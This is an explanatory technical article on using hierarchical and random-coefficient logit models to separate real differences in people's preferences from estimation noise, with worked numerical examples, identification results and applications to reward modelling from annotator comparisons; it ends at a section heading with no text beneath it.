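# Separating real differences in people's preferences from estimation noise with hierarchical models

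## Why estimated preferences differ more than people do

Economists, psychologists, marketing researchers and computer scientists all infer what people want from what they choose. A transport planner uses commuters' choices between train and car to work out how much they mind an extra minute of travel, and a robotics engineer uses the way a driver steers through traffic to work out what the driver was trying to achieve. Researchers usually estimate one number for each feature of the options, and they often want a separate set of numbers for each person because people differ.

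Each person usually makes only a modest number of choices, so estimates of their preferences are too high for some people and too low for others. The estimates would therefore differ even if everyone had the same preferences. Part of the spread in any table of individual estimates is heterogeneity, meaning real differences between people, and part is estimation noise. A hierarchical model divides the observed variation between these two sources by jointly estimating the spread of preferences in the population and each person's place in it.

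### Choice data and the logit rule

Choice data record which option a person chose and which they passed over. Train's standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, gives the examples of a customer choosing among competing products and a survey respondent picking a number from 1 to 5 on a rating scale. The analyst describes each option by its features, such as price or travel time. A preference weight measures how much one unit of a feature counts for a person; economists call it a taste, and computer scientists call it a reward weight. An option's utility for that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

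Real people do not always take the option with the highest utility on such a tally. The same commuter takes the train on Monday and the car on Tuesday, at the same prices. Random utility models deal with this by adding to each option's utility a term that the analyst cannot see. The person does see it, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, and takes the best option once it counts, so the choice looks random only from outside. If the hidden terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing option A over option B has a simple form:

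P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U_A − U_B)))

Here U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options. Economists call this the logit rule, and its general form for any number of options is the softmax function used in machine learning. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility, so raising both utilities by the same amount doesn't change them.

The scale λ, also called the inverse temperature, controls how noisy choices are. As λ approaches zero, both options become equally likely whatever their utilities, and as λ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. The primer *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* treats λ as a single number per session for each individual. Because λ only multiplies the utilities in the formula, we can estimate the product of scale and weight from the choices, but not either one separately. The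 Transport and Mobility Laboratory therefore sets the scale to 1 in its lecture slides on the logit model and warns that a quantity can exist without being identifiable.

Many decisions come in sequences, where an action matters mostly because of what it leads to. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, from a record of such sequences. It can use the same logit rule, with long-run values in place of utilities. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person can expect next. For example, a driver gains nothing immediately by moving into a slow lane that leads to an exit, but the long-run value of the move includes reaching the exit. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a demonstration as a product of logit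 probabilities, one for each step, with a scale parameter for their confidence in the demonstrator. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the econometricians' model of sequential choice and a common form of IRL predict exactly the same behaviour once their conventions match. Sequences add the difficulty that many reward functions can explain the same actions, but having few observations causes noise in the same way.

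### Twenty choices from identical people

Suppose each person in a group makes 20 independent choices between options A and B, which are identical except that A has one more unit of a single feature. Everyone's true weight on that feature is 1, and the scale is 1, so each person chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. People pick A 14.6 times on average, but individual counts vary by chance.

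To estimate a person's weight, the analyst runs the rule backwards. The logit rule makes the odds of A against B equal to e raised to the weight, so the best-fitting weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. Someone who picks A 15 times out of 20 gets an estimate of ln(15/5) = ln 3 = 1.10. Someone who picks it 18 times gets ln(18/2) = ln 9 = 2.20. On paper the feature matters twice as much to that person, although the two have the same true weight and differ by three choices. The binomial distribution says how often such counts turn up among identical people:

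| Times A chosen, out of 20 | Estimated weight | Share of identical people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 or below | 2% |
| 12 | 0.41 | 8% |
| 15 | 1.10 | 20% |
| 18 | 2.20 | 5% |
| 20 | no finite estimate | 0.2% |

The expected size of the error depends on how much information each choice provides about the weight. For a one-unit difference between the options, this Fisher information is p(1 − p), here 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. It is largest when both options are equally likely to be chosen and falls towards zero as the choice becomes certain, because a predictable outcome adds little information about the weight. Twenty choices provide 20 × 0.197 = 3.93 units of information. The sampling variance σ² is the reciprocal of this total, about 0.25, and the standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.50.

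So a group of identical people would produce estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the weight itself. The formula is a large-sample approximation. An exact binomial calculation, leaving out the one person in 500 who always picks A, gives a standard deviation of 0.56 around an average of 1.07. Halving the standard error would take four times as many choices, or 80 per person. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) used a choice experiment with 15 choices per person, which would give a standard error of 0.58 in this example. In a real survey, researchers also have to estimate several weights from the same few answers.

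### Splitting the variance

Each estimate is the person's true weight plus an error. Across a group of people this gives

variance of the estimates = between-person variance + average sampling variance

The between-person variance, written τ², is the variance of the true weights. If people are identical, τ² is zero and all the spread in the estimates is sampling variance. If the true weights instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, τ² is 0.25. The average sampling variance rises slightly, to about 0.27, because people with strong preferences choose more predictably, so each of their choices reveals less. The estimates then have a variance of about 0.25 + 0.27 = 0.52, and an analyst who treats their standard deviation as the spread of true preferences will report about 0.72 instead of 0.50.

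The equation holds exactly if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average zero at any given true weight, because the errors are then uncorrelated with the true weights. If people with larger weights tend to have larger positive errors, the equation understates the variance of the estimates by twice the covariance of weight and error. Even when the estimates are unbiased, the errors can vary more for some people than for others, so the equation uses the average sampling variance.

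Estimates from the logit rule meet this condition only roughly. The average error is zero by symmetry at a true weight of 0 but about 0.07 at a true weight of 1, so the method exaggerates stronger preferences more. At a true weight of 2, about 8% of people pick A all 20 times and have no finite estimate, so dropping them removes people with strong preferences. With 20 choices, these distortions are modest for weights near 1. With five choices, the two-step approach becomes unworkable, because one in five people with a weight of 1 would pick A every time and have no finite estimate.

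The noise share depends on the task and the quantity being estimated. *Modeling inter-trial variability of pointing movements during visuomotor adaptation* measured it for a movement task, where the same decomposition applies. The researchers fitted a learning model to 49 people in two experiments, simulated 600 new sequences from each fitted set of parameters, and refitted the model to all 58,800 simulated sequences. Differences among refits from the same set of parameters had to be estimation noise. This noise equaled between 20% and 46% of the observed variance between people, depending on the parameter.

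### One estimate for all, one per person, or something between

An analyst with choices from many people can fit a single weight to everyone's data, called complete pooling, or fit each person separately, called no pooling. A hierarchical model does partial pooling. It treats each person's weight as a draw from a population distribution and estimates the mean and variance of that distribution from everyone's choices. As a tutorial for the statistical software Stan explains, complete pooling sets the population variance to zero, no pooling sets it to infinity, and partial pooling estimates it.

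The tutorial analyzes the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season. Each at-bat has two possible outcomes, a hit or a miss, like a choice between A and B. Complete pooling assumes that all players have the same ability and estimates their chance of a hit at 0.27, with an 80% interval from 0.25 to 0.29. No pooling estimates each player's chance separately, giving 0.40 for the player with the best start and 0.17 for the one with the worst. No player had sustained 0.40 over a season for about 30 years, so these separate estimates are almost certainly too spread out.

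The 18 observed batting averages have a variance of 0.00485, and chance alone would produce about 0.00433, roughly nine-tenths of it. The remainder implies a standard deviation in true ability of about 0.023, compared with 0.070 in the observed averages. The rest of the season provides a check, because most players had several hundred more at-bats. The standard deviation of their averages over that period was 0.041, or about 0.031 after removing the remaining chance variation. With only 18 players, neither estimate of the spread in ability is precise, but both are far below 0.070. Thurman Munson hit 0.178 in his first 45 at-bats (8 hits) and 0.316 over the rest of the season.

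Complete pooling is useful when data are scarce. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) recommends it as a natural first option because it has the fewest parameters and predicts unseen data more robustly than no pooling. It is the right model for the 20-choice example, because the hundred people are identical and their 2,000 choices give the shared weight a standard error of 0.05. But complete pooling is misleading when people differ. If half the group had a weight of 2 and the other half −2, the pooled estimate would be about zero, and the analyst would conclude that nobody cares about the feature.

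Fitting a separate model to each person can exaggerate the differences between people. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a study of young psychiatric inpatients with autism, found that separate models worked well enough for patients with many recorded episodes but overfitted those with few, so that chance patterns in a short record looked like traits of the patient. Such errors carry over into later analyses. *Individual differences in social information gathering revealed through Bayesian hierarchical models* warns that relating overfitted individual parameters to brain activity can produce overstated or spurious correlations.

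A hierarchical model uses the data to set a compromise between fitting each person separately and fitting a single model to everyone. In the 20-choice example, chance alone gives the number of times people pick A a standard deviation of about 2.0. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.5, that figure would rise to about 2.8. The model works from the choices themselves, so it needs no finite estimate for each person, and it attributes to real differences between people only the spread that chance does not explain. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022), which fitted all three kinds of model to drivers, describes the hierarchical model as a sliding scale between the other two, behaving like separate models where drivers vary a lot and like a single model where they vary little. The hierarchical model also moves each person's estimate towards the group mean,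 and moves it further when that person has little data. This effect is called shrinkage. The drawback is that the model relies on an assumption about the population, usually that the weights follow a normal distribution, which the data may not support.

### When to average and when to personalise

In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Greene quotes the marketing scholars Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi, who observed that economists are often more interested in aggregate effects and regard heterogeneity as a statistical nuisance. But a shop that tailors offers to each customer, or a doctor who wants to know how a patient weighs risk against benefit, needs each person's preference weights. Whether tailoring helps depends on how much of the estimated variation between people is real and how much is noise.

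Using the population average for everyone gives a mean squared error equal to the between-person variance τ², while using a separate, unbiased estimate for each person gives one equal to the average sampling variance σ². Raw individual estimates are therefore more accurate than the average only when τ² exceeds σ². With 20 choices of the kind above, that requires the true weights to have a standard deviation of more than about 0.5. Below that, an adviser who personalises using raw estimates does worse than one who treats everyone as average, because most of the variation in the estimates is noise. A well-specified hierarchical estimate does at least as well as either method.

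The same question has become important in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices which answers people prefer, typically using the same logit rule. Developers usually pool the choices of all annotators. *PEBS* (2026) argues that the pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person its own reward function. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours methods that treat disagreement between annotators as signal rather than noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly cites research that attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values.

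Some of that disagreement surely reflects real differences in preferences, but disagreement alone is weak evidence of them. In the 20-choice example, two people with identical weights who face the same pair of options choose differently 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 39% of the time. An annotation project could record that much disagreement in a population with no differences in values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical standpoint, discusses whether a reward model should aim at average utility, the utility of a subgroup, personalised utility or some robust aggregate. The choice is partly a question of values, but its practical effect depends on the between-person variance τ². If τ² is close to zero, all four aims lead to nearly the same model.

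## What data can tell disagreement between people from noise within a person

Suppose a researcher shows 1,000 people the same two answers to a question and asks each person once which is better, and half choose A and half choose B. Everyone may find the two equally good and pick at random, in which case none of the disagreement is heterogeneity. But the same split would occur if half the people were certain that A is better and the other half were certain that B is, and then all of the disagreement would be heterogeneity.

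Recruiting another million people wouldn't help tell the two populations apart, because both split evenly at any sample size. Data of a given kind identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of them would determine it uniquely. Here the labels identify the share of people who choose A, but not how much of the disagreement is noise. A hierarchical model will still return a between-person variance for such labels, but the number will come from the model's assumptions.

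### One anonymous answer each

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such labels leave open. In their model each person has a stable type, but may still answer the same question differently on different occasions. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. A score of 0 stands for any response that is neither, such as a tie, a refusal or a judgement that the two can't be compared. A person's average score, m, is the chance of choosing A minus the chance of choosing B. Three numbers then describe the population:

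- aggregate preference, μ: the mean of m across people
- persistent disagreement, v: the variance of m across people
- non-binary share, α: how often people would give a 0 response if the form allowed it

The paper's symbol for v is τ, but v differs from the between-person variance τ² because it describes people's average answers to one question, not their preference weights.

Most forms force a choice, and the model assumes that a person with a 0 response then tosses a fair coin. This gives the labels their best chance of being informative, since an unknown bias in those tosses would hide even more. Under this assumption the probability that a label favours A is (1 + μ)/2. It depends on neither v nor α, so the labels identify μ and nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same labels are compatible with every combination that satisfies

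α ≤ 1 − |μ| and v ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% of labels favour A, for example, μ is 0.4 and persistent disagreement can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.84. At 0, every person chooses A with 70% probability. At 0.84, 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. The total variance of the labels is also 0.84, so heterogeneity could account for any share of it, from none to all. Any test that uses anonymous labels to tell two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

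Other kinds of data do separate these populations. The table shows three populations that all produce an even split when each person makes one forced choice:

| Population | Labels favouring A | People who change their answer when asked again | "No preference" responses, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans one way or the other at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps, both certain | 50% | 0% | 0% |
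| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Distinguishing all three populations requires both repeating the question, which separates the two camps from the other populations, and offering "no preference" as an answer, which separates the people without a preference.

### Asking the same person twice

The central result in Saravanan and colleagues is that the covariance of two answers from the same person equals persistent disagreement. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her type. If her average score is m, the product of her answers then averages m². Across the population, the product averages the mean of m². Subtracting μ², the square of the population mean score, leaves the variance of m, which is the persistent disagreement v. Noise drops out because a chance deviation in one answer doesn't help predict the other answer.

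The result also has a version that needs only rates of disagreement:

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = v/2

Suppose two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time, and a person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. The gap is 0.30, and persistent disagreement is twice that, 0.6. The labels split evenly, so their total variance is 1, and 60% of it comes from stable differences between people and 40% from noise within them. In the earlier example of identical people with a weight of 1, two answers differ 39% of the time whether they come from two people or from one, so the gap is zero, as it should be.

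If 100 people answer twice, and μ is already known precisely from many single labels, the estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.08. A project could therefore collect most of its labels in the usual way and repeat questions for a small group of people.

Two answers per person show how much people differ but little about the pattern of the differences. A persistent disagreement of 0.6 could come from two equal camps whose members choose their favourite 89% of the time, or from a mixed population in which 60% of people are certain, split evenly between the two options, and the other 40% choose at random with equal probability. Pairs of answers would look the same in both populations. With four answers per person, 62% of people would give the same answer every time in the population with two camps, compared with 65% in the mixed one. Detecting that difference at two standard errors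 would take about a thousand people, each answering four times.

The independence assumption can fail because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. The formula then counts this repetition as stable preference. If coin-tossers repeat a remembered answer half the time, they disagree with themselves on 25% of repeats instead of 50%, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.5 when the true value is zero. In the worked example, if 30% of second answers were copies, the true value would be 0.43 rather than 0.6. A passing mood that affects both answers in one sitting also raises the estimate. Researchers can leave more time between the two answers, but people's preferences may then change, which lowers the estimate.

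Even a correct estimate of v doesn't explain why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable differences can reflect values, but can also come from people reading the task differently or applying different standards. Stable differences in how consistently people choose also count towards v.

Their experiments use only synthetic data, generated from the same model as the proofs. They include three types of question, for which the right response is to average out the noise, to personalise, or to ask for more information. The share of labels favouring A is matched across the three types. Each question has 512 anonymous labels, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and an equal number of answers that allow abstention. A rule that uses only the anonymous labels picks the right response little better than chance. Adding the repeated pairs makes it possible to tell when to personalise,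 and adding the answers that allow abstention makes it possible to tell when to ask for more information, but only a rule that uses both reliably picks the right response for all three types. These tests check the theory and the sample sizes it needs, but they can't show whether real people's repeated answers are independent.

### From variance in answers to variance in rewards

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion about rewards instead of answers. In their model, people belong to types, and each type has its own reward for every response a language model might give. They prove that, without information linking labels to annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance across people of the difference in reward between two responses. An M-estimator chooses the values that minimise an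 average loss over the data, as maximum likelihood and most machine-learning methods do. A consistent estimator converges on the true value as data accumulate. The theorem covers nearly all the estimators people use, though not every possible one.

This variance matters even to a developer who wants a single model for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but a common training method that pools everyone's labels ranks medium summaries first.

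Shirali and colleagues get around the impossibility by pairing labels from the same person. They train a model to predict whether one person will make both of two given choices, then use it to estimate the chance that someone asked the same question twice would pick A both times. Subtracting the square of A's overall share leaves the variance across people in the probability of choosing A. This variance is a quarter of the earlier covariance because choices are coded as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. The paired labels can come from different questions, so people remembering their earlier answers is less of a problem, but the model then has to extrapolate to identical questions.

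To turn this into a variance of rewards, the method divides the variance in choice probabilities by the squared slope of the logit curve. This treats the curve as a straight line near the average reward difference. In the example with 50% and 20% disagreement, the variance in probabilities is 0.15 and the slope at an even split is 0.25, so the formula gives 0.15/0.25² = 2.4. But if the population is two camps that each choose their favourite 89% of the time, their reward differences are +2.06 and −2.06, with a variance of 4.3. The approximation is too low because the curve flattens as preferences get stronger. If instead 60% of people are certain, the logit rule gives them infinite reward differences, and the variance isn't finite. Repeated answers therefore show directly that people differ, but expressing the difference in units of reward requires an assumption about the noise.

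### One choice among three options

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one choice per person can be enough to learn about heterogeneity if there are at least three options. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that choices follow the logit rule. These assumptions connect a person's answers across questions, so varying the options' features provides information about heterogeneity.

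With two options and one answer per person, these assumptions still aren't enough to tell disagreement from noise. If half the population puts a weight of β on a feature and the other half −β, every comparison splits evenly, because one group's extra choices of A offset the other group's extra choices of B. The split is the same whether β is 1 or 5, or if nobody cares about the feature.

Adding a third option makes it possible to tell a population that disagrees about a feature from one that doesn't care about it. Suppose A has one more unit of the feature than B and C, which are identical. If nobody cares about the feature, people choose A a third of the time. If half the population has a weight of 2 and the other half −2, those who like the feature choose A 79% of the time and those who dislike it 6%, for an average of 43%. With only A and B, the same groups would choose A 88% and 12% of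 the time, for an average of 50%, which is also the average if nobody cares.

Identical people with a weight of 0.39 would also choose A 43% of the time, so this one question can't distinguish them from the divided population. But when A has one *less* unit of the feature than the other options, its share falls to 25% among the identical people and stays at 43% in the divided population. Varying the features between questions therefore distinguishes a shared moderate preference from two opposed strong ones.

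A small difference in features shows why the number of options matters. If A has x more units than the other options, its share is approximately

two options: 1/2 + (x/4) × mean weight

three options: 1/3 + (2x/9) × mean weight + (x²/27) × mean squared weight

With three options, the slope of A's share gives the mean weight and its curvature gives the mean squared weight. The variance is the mean squared weight minus the square of the mean. With two options, the logit curve is symmetric around 50%, so the squared term disappears and the choices reveal the mean weight but not the variance. The symmetry breaks if everyone has the same preference for one of the two options regardless of its features, such as a habit of taking the car. Even single choices between two options then contain information about the variance.

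*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves a much more general result. Under the logit rule, one choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, without assuming that it is normal or consists of a few types. Earlier results relied on features that vary over a very wide range, but this proof needs only a small range.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem's conditions. People must choose from at least three options, whose features must vary across a region around zero. The averages of higher powers of the weights can't grow too fast, which is true of the normal distribution and most other common ones. People's weights must also be independent of the options they see. Researchers can ensure this in an experiment by assigning options at random, but it often fails in everyday data. For example, commuters who hate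 long journeys tend to live near work, so the journeys they choose between differ from other people's.

### What several choices from each person add

The result for three options is compatible with the claim that anonymous labels can't separate preferences from noise, because the two papers assume different things. Saravanan and colleagues place no restriction on how noisy a person is or on how answers to different questions relate, so a third option wouldn't help. An even three-way split could come from people picking at random or from three equal camps, each certain of a different option. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the noise follows the logit rule exactly. They use this rule and the way choices respond to features to infer whether a person would give the same answer again, which they never observe.

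Single choices can therefore mislead if the noise doesn't have the form the logit rule assumes. A got 43% of choices in the divided population, where half the people like its extra feature and half dislike it. A could get the same share in a population where nobody cares about the feature but people treat B and C as near-duplicates because their features match. The hidden terms in the utilities of B and C would then be correlated, but the logit rule assumes they are independent. An analyst who used the logit rule could easily mistake this pattern for differences in taste.

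Repeated choices by the same person, such as those in surveys and shopping records, provide direct evidence of whether people disagree. In the divided population, 31% of people choose A on both of two occasions, because the same people tend to choose it each time. If the 43% who choose A on a single occasion did so only because of correlated noise that starts afresh each time, 18% (0.43²) would choose it on both. An analyst can see this difference without the logit model, and needs the model only to convert the difference into preference weights and to combine choices from different questions. However, hidden terms that persist from one occasion to the next will still look like differences in taste.

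Comparisons between two options can also tell disagreement from noise if each person makes two choices. If half the population has a weight of 1 and half −1, people asked the same question twice give the same answer 61% of the time. This rises to 99% with weights of 5 and −5, and falls to 50% if nobody cares about the feature. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons are insufficient only for the case of one answer per person, although their abstract describes the result as applying when each person gives a finite amount of data. Knowing which two answers came from the same person is enough to separate the populations in their counterexample.

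Estimating each person's weights takes far more data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can be determined from her choice probabilities if she faces enough different comparisons, at least one for each feature in the model. But this assumes her probabilities are known, and a real person provides only a few noisy choices. A model with hundreds of features would need hundreds of varied comparisons from each person, and many more to reduce the noise. Learning the variance across a population is easier because the products of paired answers can be averaged over thousands of people.

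Chidambaram and colleagues also test three-way choices in a simulation. They create three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user chooses once among two or three short self-descriptions. Their algorithm sorts the users into groups and trains a language model for each group. Moving from two options to three raises accuracy for the opposed personalities from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, but lowers it for the third from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true personalities known reach 76% and 77% on the opposed pair. Three-way choices help where the theory predicts, but they close only a small part of the gap to those models, even though the simulated noise follows the assumed model.

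### Why the exact shape is hard to learn

The results from Fox and colleagues concern unlimited data, but a quantity that is identified can still be very hard to estimate from a limited sample. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2016) distinguishes regular identification, where the Fisher information is positive, from irregular identification, where it is zero. When identification is regular, four times as much data can halve the standard error, as in the 20-choice example, but no estimator can achieve that rate in general when identification is irregular.

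Escanciano proves that the distribution function and quantiles of the weights in a random-coefficient logit, including the median, are at best irregularly identified when the distribution can take any shape. The distribution function gives the share of people whose weight is below some value, such as the share who dislike a feature. An analyst may therefore be able to estimate the average weight well without knowing what fraction of people have a negative weight.

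The difficulty arises because choice probabilities change smoothly with the weights, while the distribution function has a sharp cut-off. For example, a person with a weight of −0.05 dislikes the feature and a person with a weight of 0.05 likes it, but they choose the option with more of it 48.8% and 51.2% of the time. Even after 1,600 choices, an estimate of either person's weight would have a standard error of 0.05. Escanciano proves that regular identification requires the quantity of interest to vary continuously with a person's weight, whereas a person's contribution to a count of people below a threshold jumps at the threshold. The mean and variance have no such jump, so this argument doesn't rule out estimating them at the usual rate.

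In related problems where researchers try to remove measurement error from a distribution, the estimation error often shrinks at a logarithmic rate as the sample grows. If the error shrank in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of people, halving it would require going from 1,000 people to a million. Escanciano doesn't establish that the rate is this slow for the random-coefficient logit, but he warns that estimates of irregularly identified quantities are likely to be unstable and to depend heavily on features of the population that the analyst doesn't know. He recommends inference methods that adapt to the unknown rate.

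Assuming a normal distribution hides the problem, because the mean and variance then determine the share of people below any threshold. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a normal distribution puts 16% of people below zero. A population split evenly between weights of 0 and 2 has the same mean and standard deviation, but nobody in it has a negative weight. When each person chooses once between two options that differ by one unit, 69.7% choose the option with more of the feature in the normal population and 69.0% in the split one. That gap would reach two standard errors only with more than 20,000 people, but an analyst who assumed normality could report a precise estimate of 16% with far fewer.

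## Random-coefficient logit: estimating how tastes are spread

The random-coefficient logit, also called mixed logit, is the standard hierarchical model for choices. It combines the logit rule with a population distribution of preference weights. Each person's weights stay the same across her choices, while the unobserved terms that make her choices look random are drawn anew for each choice. The model therefore attributes consistent patterns in a person's choices to taste and the rest to noise.

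### The likelihood of one person's choices

Let β be a person's weights and f(β | μ, Σ) the density of these weights in the population. The vector μ holds the average weight on each feature. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ holds the between-person variance τ² of each weight, and the other entries show whether people who care a lot about one feature also tend to care about another.

If the analyst knew a person's weights, the probability of her whole sequence of T choices would be the product of the logit probabilities of each one. The analyst doesn't know them, so the model averages that product over all the weights she might have:

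P(sequence) = ∫ [P(choice 1 | β) × … × P(choice T | β)] f(β | μ, Σ) dβ

The product belongs inside the integral because the same weights govern all of a person's choices. In the divided population from the earlier example, people with weights of 2 and −2 choose A over B 88% and 12% of the time, respectively. Someone who picks A ten times out of ten almost certainly has a weight of 2, and the formula gives her sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.88¹⁰, or 14%. Averaging before multiplying would give 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, because it treats each choice as if a different person had made it. This difference lets us use the likelihood to distinguish stable tastes from random choices. *logitr* (Helveston, 2022), a paper on software for fitting these models, also multiplies before averaging when the data include several choices per person.

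With one choice per person, the product has only one term, so the analyst must rely on the indirect evidence from choices among three or more options.

### Simulated maximum likelihood

The integral has no simple formula when the weights are normally distributed, so analysts approximate it by simulation:

1. Start with a guess at μ and Σ, and draw many sets of weights from the distribution they describe.
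2. For each draw, calculate the logit probability of every choice the person made and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Average the products over the draws.
4. Take the logarithm of the average and add up the logarithms for all the people.
5. Adjust μ and Σ to increase the total, and repeat until no adjustment increases it.

Suppose someone picked A 15 times out of 20, and the current guess is a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If three draws are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the probabilities of her sequence are 6.3, 12.8 and 9.8 in a million. Their average is 9.6 in a million, and the logarithm of that average, −11.55, is her contribution to the total. A real analysis uses far more than three draws.

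Steps 1 to 4 have to use the same underlying random numbers in every round, rescaled to fit the new μ and Σ. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, warn that otherwise the total changes from round to round because of the draws, and the search can't converge. The simulated probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm curve bends downwards. McFadden and Train report that this bias becomes negligible only if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the sample size, and they recommend using considerably more draws than that square root in practice.

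Many analysts use too few draws. In *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Logit Models*, Akinc and Vandebroek list four software packages with defaults of 40 to 100 draws. They find this too few when people differ a lot, because the draws then have to cover a wider range of weights. Helveston adds that the likelihood can have several local peaks, so analysts should start the search from many different points.

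### The hierarchical Bayes sampler

Bayesian estimation treats μ and Σ as uncertain too. The analyst gives each a prior distribution, which describes the values that seem plausible before seeing the data, and then draws repeatedly from the joint posterior distribution of μ, Σ and every person's weights. The usual algorithm, which Bansal, Krueger and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial Logit Models*, call the Allenby-Train procedure, cycles through three updates:

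- **Each person's weights.** Propose a small random change. Multiply the probability of the person's choices under the new weights by the population density at those weights, and divide by the same product for the old weights. Accept the change if this ratio is greater than a random number between 0 and 1.
- **The population mean.** Draw a new μ from a normal distribution centred on the average of everyone's current weights, with covariance Σ/N for N people.
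- **The covariance.** Draw a new Σ from a distribution that combines the spread of everyone's current weights around μ with the prior.

After many cycles, the analyst discards the early ones, which still depend on the starting values, and averages the rest. Bansal and colleagues adjust the size of the proposed changes so that the sampler accepts about 30% of them on average, because very small changes explore the distribution slowly and very large ones are almost always rejected.

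Simulated maximum likelihood returns a single best-fitting μ and Σ with standard errors, and estimating one person's weights takes a further calculation. The sampler returns a distribution for every quantity, including each person's weights. Bansal and colleagues also tested variational Bayes, which replaces the repeated draws with an optimisation. Most versions of it recovered the true parameters about as well as the other two methods, and one was up to 16 times faster.

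### Why the estimated spread leaves out sampling error

In the 20-choice example, separate estimates for identical people have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A mixed logit with that spread would fit the choices badly, because it adds differences in taste to the noise in each choice and so predicts more variation between people than the data contain. For 100 identical people, the observed choices are typically about 7,000 times more probable with a taste standard deviation of zero than with 0.5. Maximising the likelihood therefore moves the estimated standard deviation towards zero.

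The sampler also removes sampling error, even though it calculates the covariance from individual weights, because those weights are draws that already take the population distribution into account. Suppose the true variance and the sampling variance are both 0.25, so separate estimates have a variance of 0.50. In the sampler, each person's average draw is closer to the population mean than her separate estimate is, and these averages have a variance of only 0.125. Each person's draws also vary around her average with a variance of 0.125, which reflects the remaining uncertainty about her weight. The two variances add up to the true variance of 0.25.

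Both calculations depend on the logit rule, because it determines how random a person's choices are in the model for given weights. If some people choose less consistently than others, for example, the estimated spread of tastes can include that difference in consistency.

### Choosing the shape of the population distribution

Most analysts assume a normal distribution, which is easy to fit and needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. As in the earlier example, the shape of the distribution determines the share of people below zero, whether or not anyone dislikes the feature. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that share is 2.3%. This would be implausible for a feature such as a lower price, which almost everyone should welcome.

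A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the weight is normal, rules out negative weights. The drawback is a long upper tail, as a comparison of two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation shows:

| Distribution | Weight below 0 | Weight above 2 | Weight above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Lognormal | 0% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

*A guide to heterogeneity features captured by parametric and nonparametric mixing distributions* (Yuan, You and Boyle, 2015) compares these with more flexible shapes. A triangular distribution has upper and lower limits that the analyst can estimate from the data. The Johnson SB distribution can be lopsided or have two peaks, but its four parameters can be hard to identify. Another approach lays out a grid of possible weights and estimates the share of people at each point. It can handle hundreds of thousands of points,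 but the results depend on where the analyst places them.

How much the shape of the distribution matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. Yuan and colleagues describe research on chicken sold with extra food-safety and quality assurances, in which a niche group of shoppers would pay a premium and everyone else nothing extra. A single-peaked distribution would get the average roughly right but suggest a price too low for the niche and too high for the others.

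The problem becomes worse when analysts convert weights to money. Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on price, with the sign reversed. If the price weight is normally distributed, some people in the model have price weights very close to zero, and dividing by them gives values so large that the distribution of willingness to pay has infinite variance. In Helveston's example with yogurt purchases, replacing a shared price weight with a normally distributed one increased the estimated variance of willingness to pay for one brand about a hundredfold. Helveston recommends writing the model in terms of willingness to pay from the start, so that the analyst can choose a sensible distribution for it.

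### Why a good fit doesn't prove differences in taste

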